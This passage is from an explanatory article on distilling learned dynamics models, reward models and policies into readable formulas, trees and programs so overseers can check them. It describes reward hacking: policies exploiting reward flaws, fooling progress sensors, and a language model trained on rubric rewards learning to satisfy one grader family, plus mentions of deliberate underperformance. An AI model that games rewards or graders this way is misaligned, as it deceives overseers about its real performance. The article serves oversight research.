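| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fits the training halos less closely than the network does, but it generalizes much better to the denser ones. If it had been tested only on the training halos, it would have looked like a slightly worse copy of the network.

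### Chaos, and solutions from ten points

In the Lorenz experiment, the formulas were also worse than the network on the training trajectory but better on new ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited one trajectory. The network's design probably contributed, because its units have piecewise linear outputs and, as Cranmer and colleagues point out, such networks extrapolate in straight lines. The true equations contain products of two variables, which straight lines match only over short distances. The search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are exactly the operations in the Lorenz equations.

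The recovered formulas are still not equivalent to the Lorenz equations. The network worked in its own coordinates, but a linear change of coordinates can't turn the quadratic terms of the Lorenz equations into cubic ones. Two of the three formulas contain cubic terms, such as 0.01x₁x₂². These terms must be errors, either copied from the network or introduced by the search, and they will matter more as the variables grow.

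Results from the networks that Tan and colleagues trained on ten data points depend heavily on what people build in. For heat spreading along a rod, the distilled formula was sin(3.144x) · exp(−1.981t); the exact constants are π and 1.974. The formula for a travelling wave was about as close. For a damped oscillator, the search found the right decay rate but missed a small phase shift, which it partly offset with a frequency of 19.63 instead of 19.90. The formula matches the true motion best about a third of the way through the test period and is diverging from it by the end.

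The training already included the governing equations, and for the oscillator their constants too. The search therefore recovered solutions to known laws, which is easier than discovering the laws. An ordinary network trained on the same ten points without an equation predicted much worse.

### Training a controller inside the formula

A dynamics model can be useful without being a true law, as long as a policy trained in it also works in the system it models. SINDy-RL, by Zolman and colleagues, relies on this. SINDy ("sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics") fits dictionary models, which are built from a fixed list of functions, directly to data. It uses least squares to find a coefficient for every function on the list, deletes the functions with small coefficients, refits the rest, and repeats. This takes far less computation than evolving formulas, but it can only find weighted sums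 of functions on the list.

SINDy-RL fits many such models, each to a random resample of the data and with some functions left out. The median of each coefficient gives the working model, and the spread gives a measure of uncertainty. If Θ(s) is the row of dictionary functions evaluated at state s, and Cov(ξ) describes how the coefficients ξ vary together across the models, then:

variance of the prediction at s = Θ(s) Cov(ξ) Θ(s)ᵀ

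Suppose the model is a + bs, where a and b vary independently with variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The variance of the prediction is then 0.01 + 0.04s², which is 0.01 at s = 0 but 1.01 at s = 5. An overseer can map this variance over the state space to see where the model's predictions are uncertain. However, the variance measures only how much predictions differ among models that share a dictionary. If the dictionary lacks a function needed to describe the system, the variance may be low even though all the models are wrong.

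Training alternates between real and simulated experience:

1. Collect some data from the real system with random or simple actions.
2. Fit the dictionary models.
3. Train the policy inside them.
4. Run the policy on the real system and record what happens.
5. Refit the models to all the data and return to step 3.

The later rounds matter because random actions rarely reach the most important states, such as a balanced pole.

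In these experiments, the "real" system was a detailed simulation. The simulation that required the most computation modeled fluid flowing past a cylinder, which the policy could rotate to reduce drag. Simulating the flow takes thousands of variables, but the policy observed only the lift on the cylinder and its rate of change. The dictionary model predicted only these two values, and a second dictionary model estimated the drag, which the policy couldn't observe. One policy update needs 4,000 interactions, which took over four hours to collect in the fluid simulation and 12 seconds in the dictionary model.

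After eight rounds and 4,600 interactions with the fluid simulation, the best SINDy-RL policy reduced drag by 8.7 per cent. The best policy trained entirely in the fluid simulation reduced it by 8.9 per cent after 100,000 interactions, over 20 times as many. By 13,000 interactions, half of the 20 SINDy-RL policies had exceeded 8.9 per cent, and some had reached 11 per cent.

But the bottom quarter did badly. Zolman and colleagues explain that the models can quickly diverge, especially early in training, and then give the policy misleading rewards. Polynomial models are prone to this. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square reaches infinity after one unit of time. So an equation that is accurate for one step can be useless over a thousand. The grammar for material laws in the previous section excluded every formula that broke the second law of thermodynamics,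 but a polynomial dictionary has no comparable protection against divergence. Zolman and colleagues restarted the simulation whenever the state left a set range. They suggest building conservation laws or stability conditions into the fit, which would address the cause more directly.

SINDy-RL learned the cart-and-pole swing-up with about a hundredth of the interactions that a method without a dynamics model needed. When Zolman and colleagues replaced the dictionary models with neural networks, the policies failed to learn the task. They suspect that the networks would have succeeded with much more data, so the result supports using formulas mainly when data are scarce. The dictionary could not represent the true equations, which involve dividing one expression by another, but the model only had to be accurate enough in the states the policy visited for the policy to improve.

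A smaller study, *Learning from Less* (Dixit, Khan and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the choice of dictionary matters. It fitted SINDy models to two standard test problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Adding sines and cosines to a dictionary of polynomials reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.0053 to 0.000003, presumably because the valley is a sine curve. In Lunar Lander, where a craft fires its engines to land, the same addition increased the error slightly.

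Dixit and colleagues needed only 75 recorded steps for Mountain Car and 1,000 for Lunar Lander to build their models, and policies trained in these models behaved much like those trained in the original environments. But the recorded steps came from agents already trained in the original environments, so these counts leave out the experience needed to train those agents.

### Using the formula to test what a network has learned

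The particle experiments suggest testing any network that predicts motion by extracting a formula from it and checking whether that formula is the true law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position and were far more accurate than assuming that each planet stays where it is.

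The transformer has no part that corresponds to a force, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet. They used PySR to look for a formula linking its predicted forces to the two masses and the distance between them. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

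To check whether the search had failed only because it was too weak, Vafa and colleagues ran it on a simple model. This model received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from it in all five samples, so the transformer's answers did not follow the law closely enough for a capable search to find it.

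The comparison somewhat favors the simple model, which was told the planet's mass. The transformer could only infer the mass from two true force values that Vafa and colleagues supplied for each test orbit. The mass can't be inferred from the orbit alone because it cancels out of the planet's motion, just as the receiving particle's mass did in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. But the missing mass can't be the whole explanation for the transformer's poor predictions. In a separate test on the Sun's planets, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor.

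Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules and behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for the second claim. Three of them leave out distance and, apart from a constant multiplier, can only vary between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces vary by factors of many thousands. These three formulas probably fit the transformer's answers badly. When no short formula fits, the search returns whichever one scores best on that sample, so the formulas can differ even if the network does the same thing every time.

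The formulas also describe the transformer after its extra training on forces, so the original may have predicted orbits using a different law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility with smaller transformers in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first identified a handicap in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code at the start of training. Even after training, the codes reflected the true layout of space only roughly. They used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received as input.

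With only two past positions, the network has little choice but to compute something like a force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so only the acceleration is left to work out. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers reproduces a chosen quantity. The probes accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in force. For a network given 100 past positions, the figure fell to about 90 per cent, but the probes accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit. This network seems to have learned Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's, and its predictions were more accurate.

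This evidence has limits too. Liu and colleagues used a single central mass throughout, so the force depended only on the planet's position and was easier to represent than in the original experiment. Vafa and colleagues also point out that a probe can find a quantity the network never uses. Even so, a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different, equally real regularity.

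Distillation is therefore better at confirming a law than at ruling one out. If a short formula matches a component's outputs on new inputs, it describes what the component computes on similar inputs, regardless of the internal mechanism. If the search fails, the network may have no simple rule, or its rule may need variables that weren't included in the search. A control like the one Vafa and colleagues used can show that the search is strong enough to find the expected law, but it can't test for laws that nobody thought of. The more accurate of Liu and colleagues' networks takes 200 raw coordinates as input, far too many for current symbolic regression, so someone would first have to guess to look for the orbit's shape.

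## Can a learned reward model be turned into a formula or program?

The reward model is the component an overseer has most reason to read, because it stands in for what people want and has no physical counterpart to check it against, as a formula for an orbit has in real planets. Reading it can show what training pushes the system to achieve, which a policy doesn't show because it gives only the action taken in each state. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) add that a reward helps predict how an agent would act in a different body or environment, whereas a policy is tied to the one it trained in.

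Rewards are also unusually hard to copy. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so if a formula overrates some odd state, the policy will tend to move toward that state. A low average error over typical states does little to prevent this. But two reward functions can assign very different values and still produce the same behaviour, so a formula may disagree with the network almost everywhere without changing what a policy learns.

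### Measuring whether two rewards agree

Doubling every reward doesn't change which decisions are best, and neither do some additions to the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charging point, and its designers add a small reward for each metre it moves closer and subtract the same amount for each metre it moves away. A detour that ends where it began adds nothing to the total, so the best route stays the same. This is an example of potential-based shaping, in which designers choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Over a long run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(first state), which doesn't depend on the policy.

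Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure that ignores both kinds of change, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It first strips out any shaping by replacing each reward R with:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, and E means an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If someone adds shaping to R, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two stripped rewards over a chosen set of moves:

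EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The square root makes small disagreements look large. For example, a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

EPIC distance can detect differences between rewards that don't show up in the behaviour of trained policies. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid, one of which penalises falling off a cliff. Both rewards have the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best route under the reward with the penalty stays further from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even though policies trained on the grid without slipping would behave identically.

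Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimizing one in place of the other. A policy that is best for one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) under the other, where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K grows if the policies make moves that the comparison rarely sampled. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and K at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.06 allows a loss of about 96 times the typical reward, nearly as much as a policy would collect by earning that reward at every step.

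The dependence on sampling matters more than the looseness. To demonstrate this dependence, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards. The middle columns give each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on moves sampled in three ways, and the last column gives the true score of a policy trained on that reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

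| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | Policy's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the best of the three on random moves or an expert's moves, because only the mixture reached the bad spot. A formula that matches a reward network on ordinary data could mislead in the same way, so anyone distilling a reward has to compare the formula with the network on states that a policy will visit after training on the formula. Having a formula makes this easier, because one can often solve for the inputs that maximise it and then query the network on them. But the network's scores may be unreliable on those inputs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes a related criticism of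 EPIC, whose first step evaluates learned rewards on moves outside their training data.

### Formulas fitted to recorded rewards

Zolman and colleagues fitted dictionary models to recorded rewards in two of the tasks they studied because the policy couldn't observe the rewarded quantity.

One task was to make a simulated swimmer with three jointed segments travel as far as possible. The reward was the forward velocity of the body's centre, but the sensors reported the velocity v of the front tip. Zolman and colleagues found that v alone was a suitable substitute, and the final formula consists mostly of that term:

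r = 0.917v + 0.141v² − 0.086θ²

Here θ is the body's orientation. Twenty policies trained in parallel, and the worst periodically restarted as altered copies of the best. The best policy trained with formulas for both the dynamics and the reward scored nearly 30 per cent higher than the best one trained in the original simulation, and needed a fiftieth of the interactions.

Reading the formula reveals that it can reward swimming backwards. Because of the v² term, the reward stops falling at v = −3.25 as the swimmer goes backwards faster, and it becomes positive beyond v = −6.5 if θ is zero. The learned model allows speeds up to 10, at which a swimmer going backwards would earn 4.9 per step. The real swimmer probably never moves that fast, but a policy would exploit this kind of error if it could. A grammar that made the reward non-decreasing in v would have excluded this one.

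Drag on the rotating cylinder was harder to capture with a formula. The ten-term formula used the lift, its rate of change and the control signal. Its moment-to-moment predictions were poor. Averaged over one second, they correlated weakly with the true reward at first, and more strongly after Zolman and colleagues refitted the formula to data from the policy's own runs. Policies trained on it still reduced drag, so a reward can guide learning well without accurately describing the objective. Zolman and colleagues didn't try to distil the cart-and-pole reward because they already had its equation. They also expected it to be difficult, because the reward is a product of four factors that are each roughly quadratic near the balance point, which needs a polynomial of degree eight.

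### Trees learned from preferences

When nobody can write down or record a reward, developers often ask people to compare pairs of recorded runs. A common assumption links the answers to the total rewards G₁ and G₂ of the two runs:

probability of preferring run 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(G₁ − G₂))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one run's total reward is 1 higher than another's, a person prefers it about 73 per cent of the time. Training usually adjusts a neural network until its rewards fit people's choices between runs. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) fits a decision tree instead. Each branch compares one measurement with a threshold, and each leaf holds a reward.

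The method estimates a score for each run from the comparisons, then divides that score evenly among the run's steps. Suppose two ten-step runs have scores of 10 and 2, or 1 and 0.2 per step. If the first run spends eight steps in a leaf of the tree and the second spends two, the leaf's reward is the average over those ten steps, (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.84. The method adds the branches that best separate high and low scores, then removes those that don't justify their added complexity. Its weakness is that every state on a good run gets some credit, whether or not it helped.

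Bewley and Lecue used about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program answered the comparisons using the true reward, policies trained on the trees did as well as policies trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in two others. With answers from 62 people, the method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed for a maze and for a car that had to reach a randomly placed goal.

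The mistake is visible in the car's tree, which rewarded reaching the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most successful runs in the data drove straight ahead, so the tree had rewarded features that successful runs shared. In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the policy learned to land the spacecraft. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the policy learned to crash. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending too fast, and the landings became soft.

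*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared improved trees with networks on three simulated aircraft tasks, using 1,000 comparisons answered by a program. The improved trees choose branches that directly improve the prediction of preferences, while older trees choose branches that reduce the variation in scores within each leaf. The table gives the median loss in performance over ten runs, on a scale where 0 matches a policy with access to the true reward and 1 matches random actions.

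| Task | Network | Newer tree | Older tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The newer trees had around 20 leaves and did only slightly worse than the networks on the last two tasks. In formation flying and landing, the trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the networks, but the resulting policies were worse. Agreement with people's choices, like average error, is therefore an incomplete test of a reward.

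Bewley and colleagues examined one tree for the chase task. Its 17 leaves included the crucial rule, a heavy penalty below an altitude of 50, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones. It did not capture the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because none of its branches split on a distance below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, which the researchers traced to a single time step in an otherwise good run. They could also trace the altitude penalty to 30 time steps in four runs, and then to the comparisons those runs had lost. It would be hard to trace a neural network's rewards in the same way.

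Reading a tree can also show that a learned reward is missing a rule. Kalra and Brown used trees with soft branches, which send each state partly left and partly right so that the tree can be trained like an ordinary neural network. In their version of the cart-and-pole task, the pole starts upright, and a run is good while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Their data came from random actions, under which the pole nearly always fell before the cart strayed. The resulting tree had three branches, and none clearly captured the limit on position. Policies trained on it still did about as well as those trained on a network's reward when the cart started near the centre, so testing only from there would not have exposed the problem. Kalra and Brown also found that blending all the leaves gives smoother rewards that are better for training,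 while using only the most likely leaf gives a reward that people can follow. If the policy trains on the blend, the simpler tree only approximates the reward it optimises.

### Programs and weighted sums

Language models can now write the structure of a reward and let a numerical search set its constants. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms with a system called FLORA. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and objects in five video demonstrations, and a language model writes programs that turn these positions into a measure of progress. The search then tunes thresholds and weights so that progress rises over time and the program identifies each stage of the task. The language model uses the results to revise the best programs.

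In simulation, Xu and colleagues used each reward to rank successful, partly successful and random runs. FLORA's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's own ranking, compared with 0.53 for the best trained reward model. With FLORA, a real robot arm learned to open a box and insert a peg in 20 minutes, succeeding in all 20 trials of each task. With the trained model's reward, it succeeded in 8 trials of opening the box and 5 of inserting the peg. Unscrewing a bulb was harder, and the arm using FLORA succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour.

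Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a transformer trained on the same inputs and objective. The transformer tracked progress in successful runs slightly better than the program, but its ranking score was lower, at 0.60. They conclude that a network can't learn to recognize failure from successes alone without the structure a program provides. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one comparison, and the gap was much smaller when objects started in new positions (0.57 against 0.52).

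FLORA uses the program's output only as a potential for reward shaping, so the program can't change which policy is best. Xu and colleagues describe this as eliminating reward hacking by construction. But the objective is still whatever signal reports task success, which apparently came from a classifier in the robot experiments. If that classifier is easy to fool, the best policy still fools it. An overseer who reads the program learns how the robot is guided during training, but almost nothing about what counts as success.

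In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the reliability of a reward program depends on whether its code and variables capture the intended objective, and that the necessary variables are often unavailable outside simulation. This is less of a problem for Memery and Subr (2026), who work inside physics simulators in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*. They evolve small programs that detect events such as a ball bouncing off a wall, then use these detectors to turn a goal stated in words into a reward program.

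The simplest readable reward is a weighted sum. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes choosing the weights by asking hypothetical questions. For a taxi, one question might be whether someone would rather save ten minutes or five dollars, and the answer shows whether they value a minute at more than 50 cents. Each question is chosen to roughly halve the remaining possibilities, so with two terms, ten answers narrow the range about a thousandfold. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of terms. By default, the weights can't be negative, so the reward never falls when one of its terms improves.

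Shi and Knox note that the answers can never conflict, since each question divides only the possibilities that remain. But a wrong answer permanently rules out the right weights without producing any visible conflict. The aircraft trees, by comparison, performed nearly as well with up to about 20 per cent wrong answers.

All of these methods fit recorded rewards, preferences, demonstrations or descriptions, so they replace a trained reward model instead of imitating one. The tree methods could easily become distillation if a trained reward network labelled the comparisons. The aircraft experiments come close to testing this, but their labels came from a short handwritten function, which is probably easier to copy than a network.

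### What a monotone reward rules out

Suppose a delivery robot's reward at each step is:

r = 2 log(1 + p) − 0.5e²

Here p is the progress made and e is the energy used, and neither is ever negative. By the rules for monotone expressions, r is non-decreasing in p and non-increasing in e. The slopes confirm this, since 2/(1 + p), the slope in p, is always positive, and −e, the slope in e, is never positive.

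The robot therefore can't raise its score for a step by making less progress with the same energy, or by using more energy for the same progress. This holds for every pair of values, including untested ones, so unlike the swimmer's score, this one has no distant region where the trend reverses.

But monotonicity doesn't determine how heavily the reward weighs progress against energy. If each unit of energy produces one unit of progress, the best choice is e = 1, where the marginal reward for progress, 2/(1 + e), equals the marginal penalty for energy, e. If the 2 in the formula were 20, the same proof would still hold, but the best choice would be e = 4, so the robot would use four times as much energy.

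A guarantee about single steps also doesn't prevent a robot from exploiting the reward over several steps. Suppose p counts forward movement and records a setback as zero. A robot that uses one unit of energy to advance one unit receives a reward of 2 log 2 − 0.5, or about 0.89. Going back gives it −0.5. Each round trip therefore adds about 0.39, and the robot could keep collecting reward by moving back and forth forever. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, but potential-based shaping does, because it penalizes the return trip.

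The formula also can't penalise what it doesn't measure. If the robot cuts a corner by driving through a flower bed, and neither p nor e registers the damage, the reward is the same as if the flowers weren't there. And because the reward always increases with measured progress, the robot can raise it by fooling the sensor that measures progress.

### Rubrics for language models

The reward models used to train language models are much harder to replace, because they score text. A formula needs numbers as inputs, and no short formula computes how honest or helpful an answer is from its words. The usual approach is to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria in plain language. Another language model then judges the answer against each criterion, and the results are combined.

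*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's language model should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into rubric items, and the researchers fitted rewards to rankings of responses. They split items that mixed different behaviours so that they could adjust each behaviour's effect on the reward separately. Although deliberate underperformance matters a good deal for safety, they left it out, among other behaviours, because no one can detect it from a single response without knowing what the model is capable of.

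Other projects derive the criteria from examples. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that rubrics built from as few as 70 samples rival or exceed fully trained reward models. Matching a reward model's accuracy doesn't mean reproducing its judgments, since the two can make different mistakes. *ARCANE* (2025) produced rubrics of about 12 criteria, each 17 or 18 tokens long, close in size to its reference rubrics. People can read a rubric that short, but its length doesn't show whether it captures the right things.

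*Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) reports that its learned rules for essay scoring overlapped with experts' rules more than chance would explain (p = 0.024). The researchers also generated 15 sets of rules and measured the similarity of each pair by dividing the content the two sets shared by their combined content. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers call this high similarity, but it also means that two typical sets shared only about a third of their combined content. An overseer who read one set would therefore have read one plausible account of how to score an essay, among others.

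These figures compare rubrics with people, with reference rubrics or with one another. To judge a distillation, we would instead need to know how often the rubric and a trained preference model choose the same answer from a pair, including pairs written by a model that has trained on the rubric. Nobody seems to have applied a convex or monotone grammar to a large preference model, although an obscure attempt may exist.

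A rubric with non-negative weights is already monotone in a limited sense, because satisfying another criterion never lowers the total. The difficulty is in judging whether a criterion is satisfied. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on rubric rewards, with readable criteria but a neural network judging whether each was met. It then graded the model's answers to medical questions with three other language models. According to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the answers covered 5.5 points more of the rubric than before training but scored 28.1 points lower on criteria from physicians. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the grader used in training, reported a larger gain (17.7 points) and a smaller loss (8.2). The third grader, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of the physicians' criteria that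 Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5 per cent before training to between 44 and 46 per cent afterwards. The model had probably learned to satisfy one family of graders in particular.

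## Can a neural policy be turned into a program and proved safe?

Researchers have turned trained policies into decision trees, polynomials and lists of rules, and have proved properties of a few of the results. Policies are hard to copy well mainly because their actions affect which states come next. A copy that agrees with the network in almost every state the network visits can still reach different states because of the few actions that differ.

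Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, copied a Lunar Lander network into lists of if-then rules. The simplest method fitted rules to a record of what the network did on its own flights. Finer rules matched the network's choices more often on held-out states from those flights, but nearly every landing failed however fine the rules were. The rules' average scores ranged from −467 to −240, while the network scored 221.

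A well-trained network rarely lets the craft tilt far, so its flights contain few examples of recovering from a steep tilt. If a copy fires the wrong engine even once, the craft tilts further than it would have under the network. The copy's rules for this new state were fitted to less data, so it is more likely to make another error.

The damage grows quickly with the length of the task. If a copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step and earns nothing afterwards, it loses on average about 19 steps' worth of reward in a 200-step task and about 70 in a 400-step task.

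The standard remedy is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011. It runs the copy, records the states the copy reaches, gets the teacher's action for each one, and refits the copy to all the data so far. DAgger raised the scores of Garrido-Merchán's rule lists to −201 for the coarsest and 155 for the finest.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger in 2018 by taking account of how much each mistake costs. Their method, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and letting the teacher make every later choice. V(s) is the total if the teacher makes the first choice too. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst possible action there:

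w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy, which in the first round is the teacher, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, picking states with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a decision tree to the new training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. The table shows how the weights work for ten recorded cart-and-pole states, nine of one kind and one of another.

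| State | Value of pushing left | Value of pushing right | Weight | Times recorded | Expected share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole almost upright | 100 | 99 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
| Pole leaning far to the right | 5 | 95 | 90 | 1 | 91% |

Suppose the tree is so small that it must choose the same action in both kinds of state. Without weights, it pushes left, which agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten states but causes a loss of 90 in the other. With weights, it pushes right, which agrees with the teacher in only one state but causes a total loss of 9 in the other nine.

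Suppose the teacher could expect a total reward of 100 from the starting state, but only 97 if it took over after the copy's first action. That action loses 3. Over a full run, the losses from the copy's actions add up, on average, to the difference between the teacher's total reward and the copy's, which is why they are the right thing to count. The sum covers the states that the copy visits, so VIPER has to run the copy.

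VIPER departs from this ideal in two ways. First, it weights each state by its worst action rather than the action the copy chose. This makes no difference when the copy is wrong in a state with only two actions, but with three or more, a state with one disastrous action gets a high weight even if the copy only confuses two harmless ones. Second, when a network outputs action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities. This treats the network's confidence as a sign of how much the choice matters, but a network can give one action a high probability even when the others would do almost as well.

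Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how far a copy can fall short of its teacher, but the proof requires a convex fitting problem, and fitting a decision tree isn't one. The case for weighting states when fitting trees is therefore experimental. On the Atari game Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes with VIPER, which uses weights, and 7,967 with DAgger, which doesn't. The weights hardly mattered in Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole tests, where trees outscored the rule lists by 76 points with weights and 79 without. The networks in those tests had no Q-values, so the study weighted each state by the gap between the network's scores for its top two actions.

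### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The VIPER paper's most complete proof concerns a one-player toy version of Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to stop it from getting past. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that, like the network it imitated, had a perfect average score over 50 test games of up to 250 steps.

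A proof that the tree never loses has to cover games of any length. Bastani and colleagues reduced this to the claim that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If the claim is true, it applies again after each return, so the game never ends. Each path through the tree is a set of linear inequalities, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the claim becomes a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which an SMT solver can check.

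The solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found they could fix this either by adding a branch at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem states or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The proof therefore applies to a repaired tree or an easier game, not to the tree that VIPER first produced. The network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others.

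They also produced two proofs for a cart and pole that start close to balance. In the first, the cart had to move right without dropping the pole. A tree with a single branch was enough for a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. But the proof covers only the first ten steps, in a simplified linear model of the motion, while the test runs lasted 200 steps.

The second proof concerns stability, meaning that the system settles back to its balance point from anywhere in some region around it. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. The reward depended only on the pole not falling, so a policy could let it wobble forever. Bastani and colleagues therefore replaced the network as teacher with a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion. This produced another tree with a single branch, but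 with a linear formula at each end.

To prove this tree stable, they searched for a function of the state that behaves like energy in a system with friction: it is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. The search took 3.9 seconds and used a polynomial approximation of the motion. The region it certified includes every state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero. The result is a stability proof, but the tree it covers is a copy of a conventional controller, not of a neural policy.

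Bastani and colleagues didn't have the equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. Instead, they calculated how far the tree's seven inputs, measurements extracted from the screen, could shift before the tree changed its action. At five random states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units. Each calculation took under three seconds, whereas a solver for neural networks took between 12 seconds and more than an hour. Such a result shows that small measurement errors won't change the action, but it doesn't show that the action is good.

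The largest tree in the paper had 9,757 nodes and controlled a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. The tree scored 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but Bastani and colleagues report no proofs about it.

### Templates and polynomials

Also in 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), which searches for a program instead of a tree. A person first writes a template in a small programming language, which might allow, for example, one if-then-else choice between two simple controllers. A search guided by a trained network then fills in the conditions and constants. Like a grammar for formulas, the template limits which policies the search can find, and a poor template rules out good ones.

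Verma and colleagues followed this in 2019 with PROPEL, which doesn't rely on a fixed teacher. It improves a policy without requiring it to be a program, finds the program that most closely imitates the result, and repeats from that program. Later rounds can make up for what earlier programs missed. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed the PIRL programs even on cart-pole.

The SINDy-RL project used polynomials, and its results depended heavily on the shape of the teacher's policy. For the pole that starts hanging down, Zolman and colleagues ran the cubic polynomial and its much larger teacher network from 15 slightly different starting positions, and the median total rewards differed by about 1 per cent. In another test, they trained the network for too long, and it became unstable near the balance point. The polynomial fitted to this network was stable and had a median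 reward about 20 per cent higher, probably because the polynomial was too smooth to copy the network's erratic behaviour.

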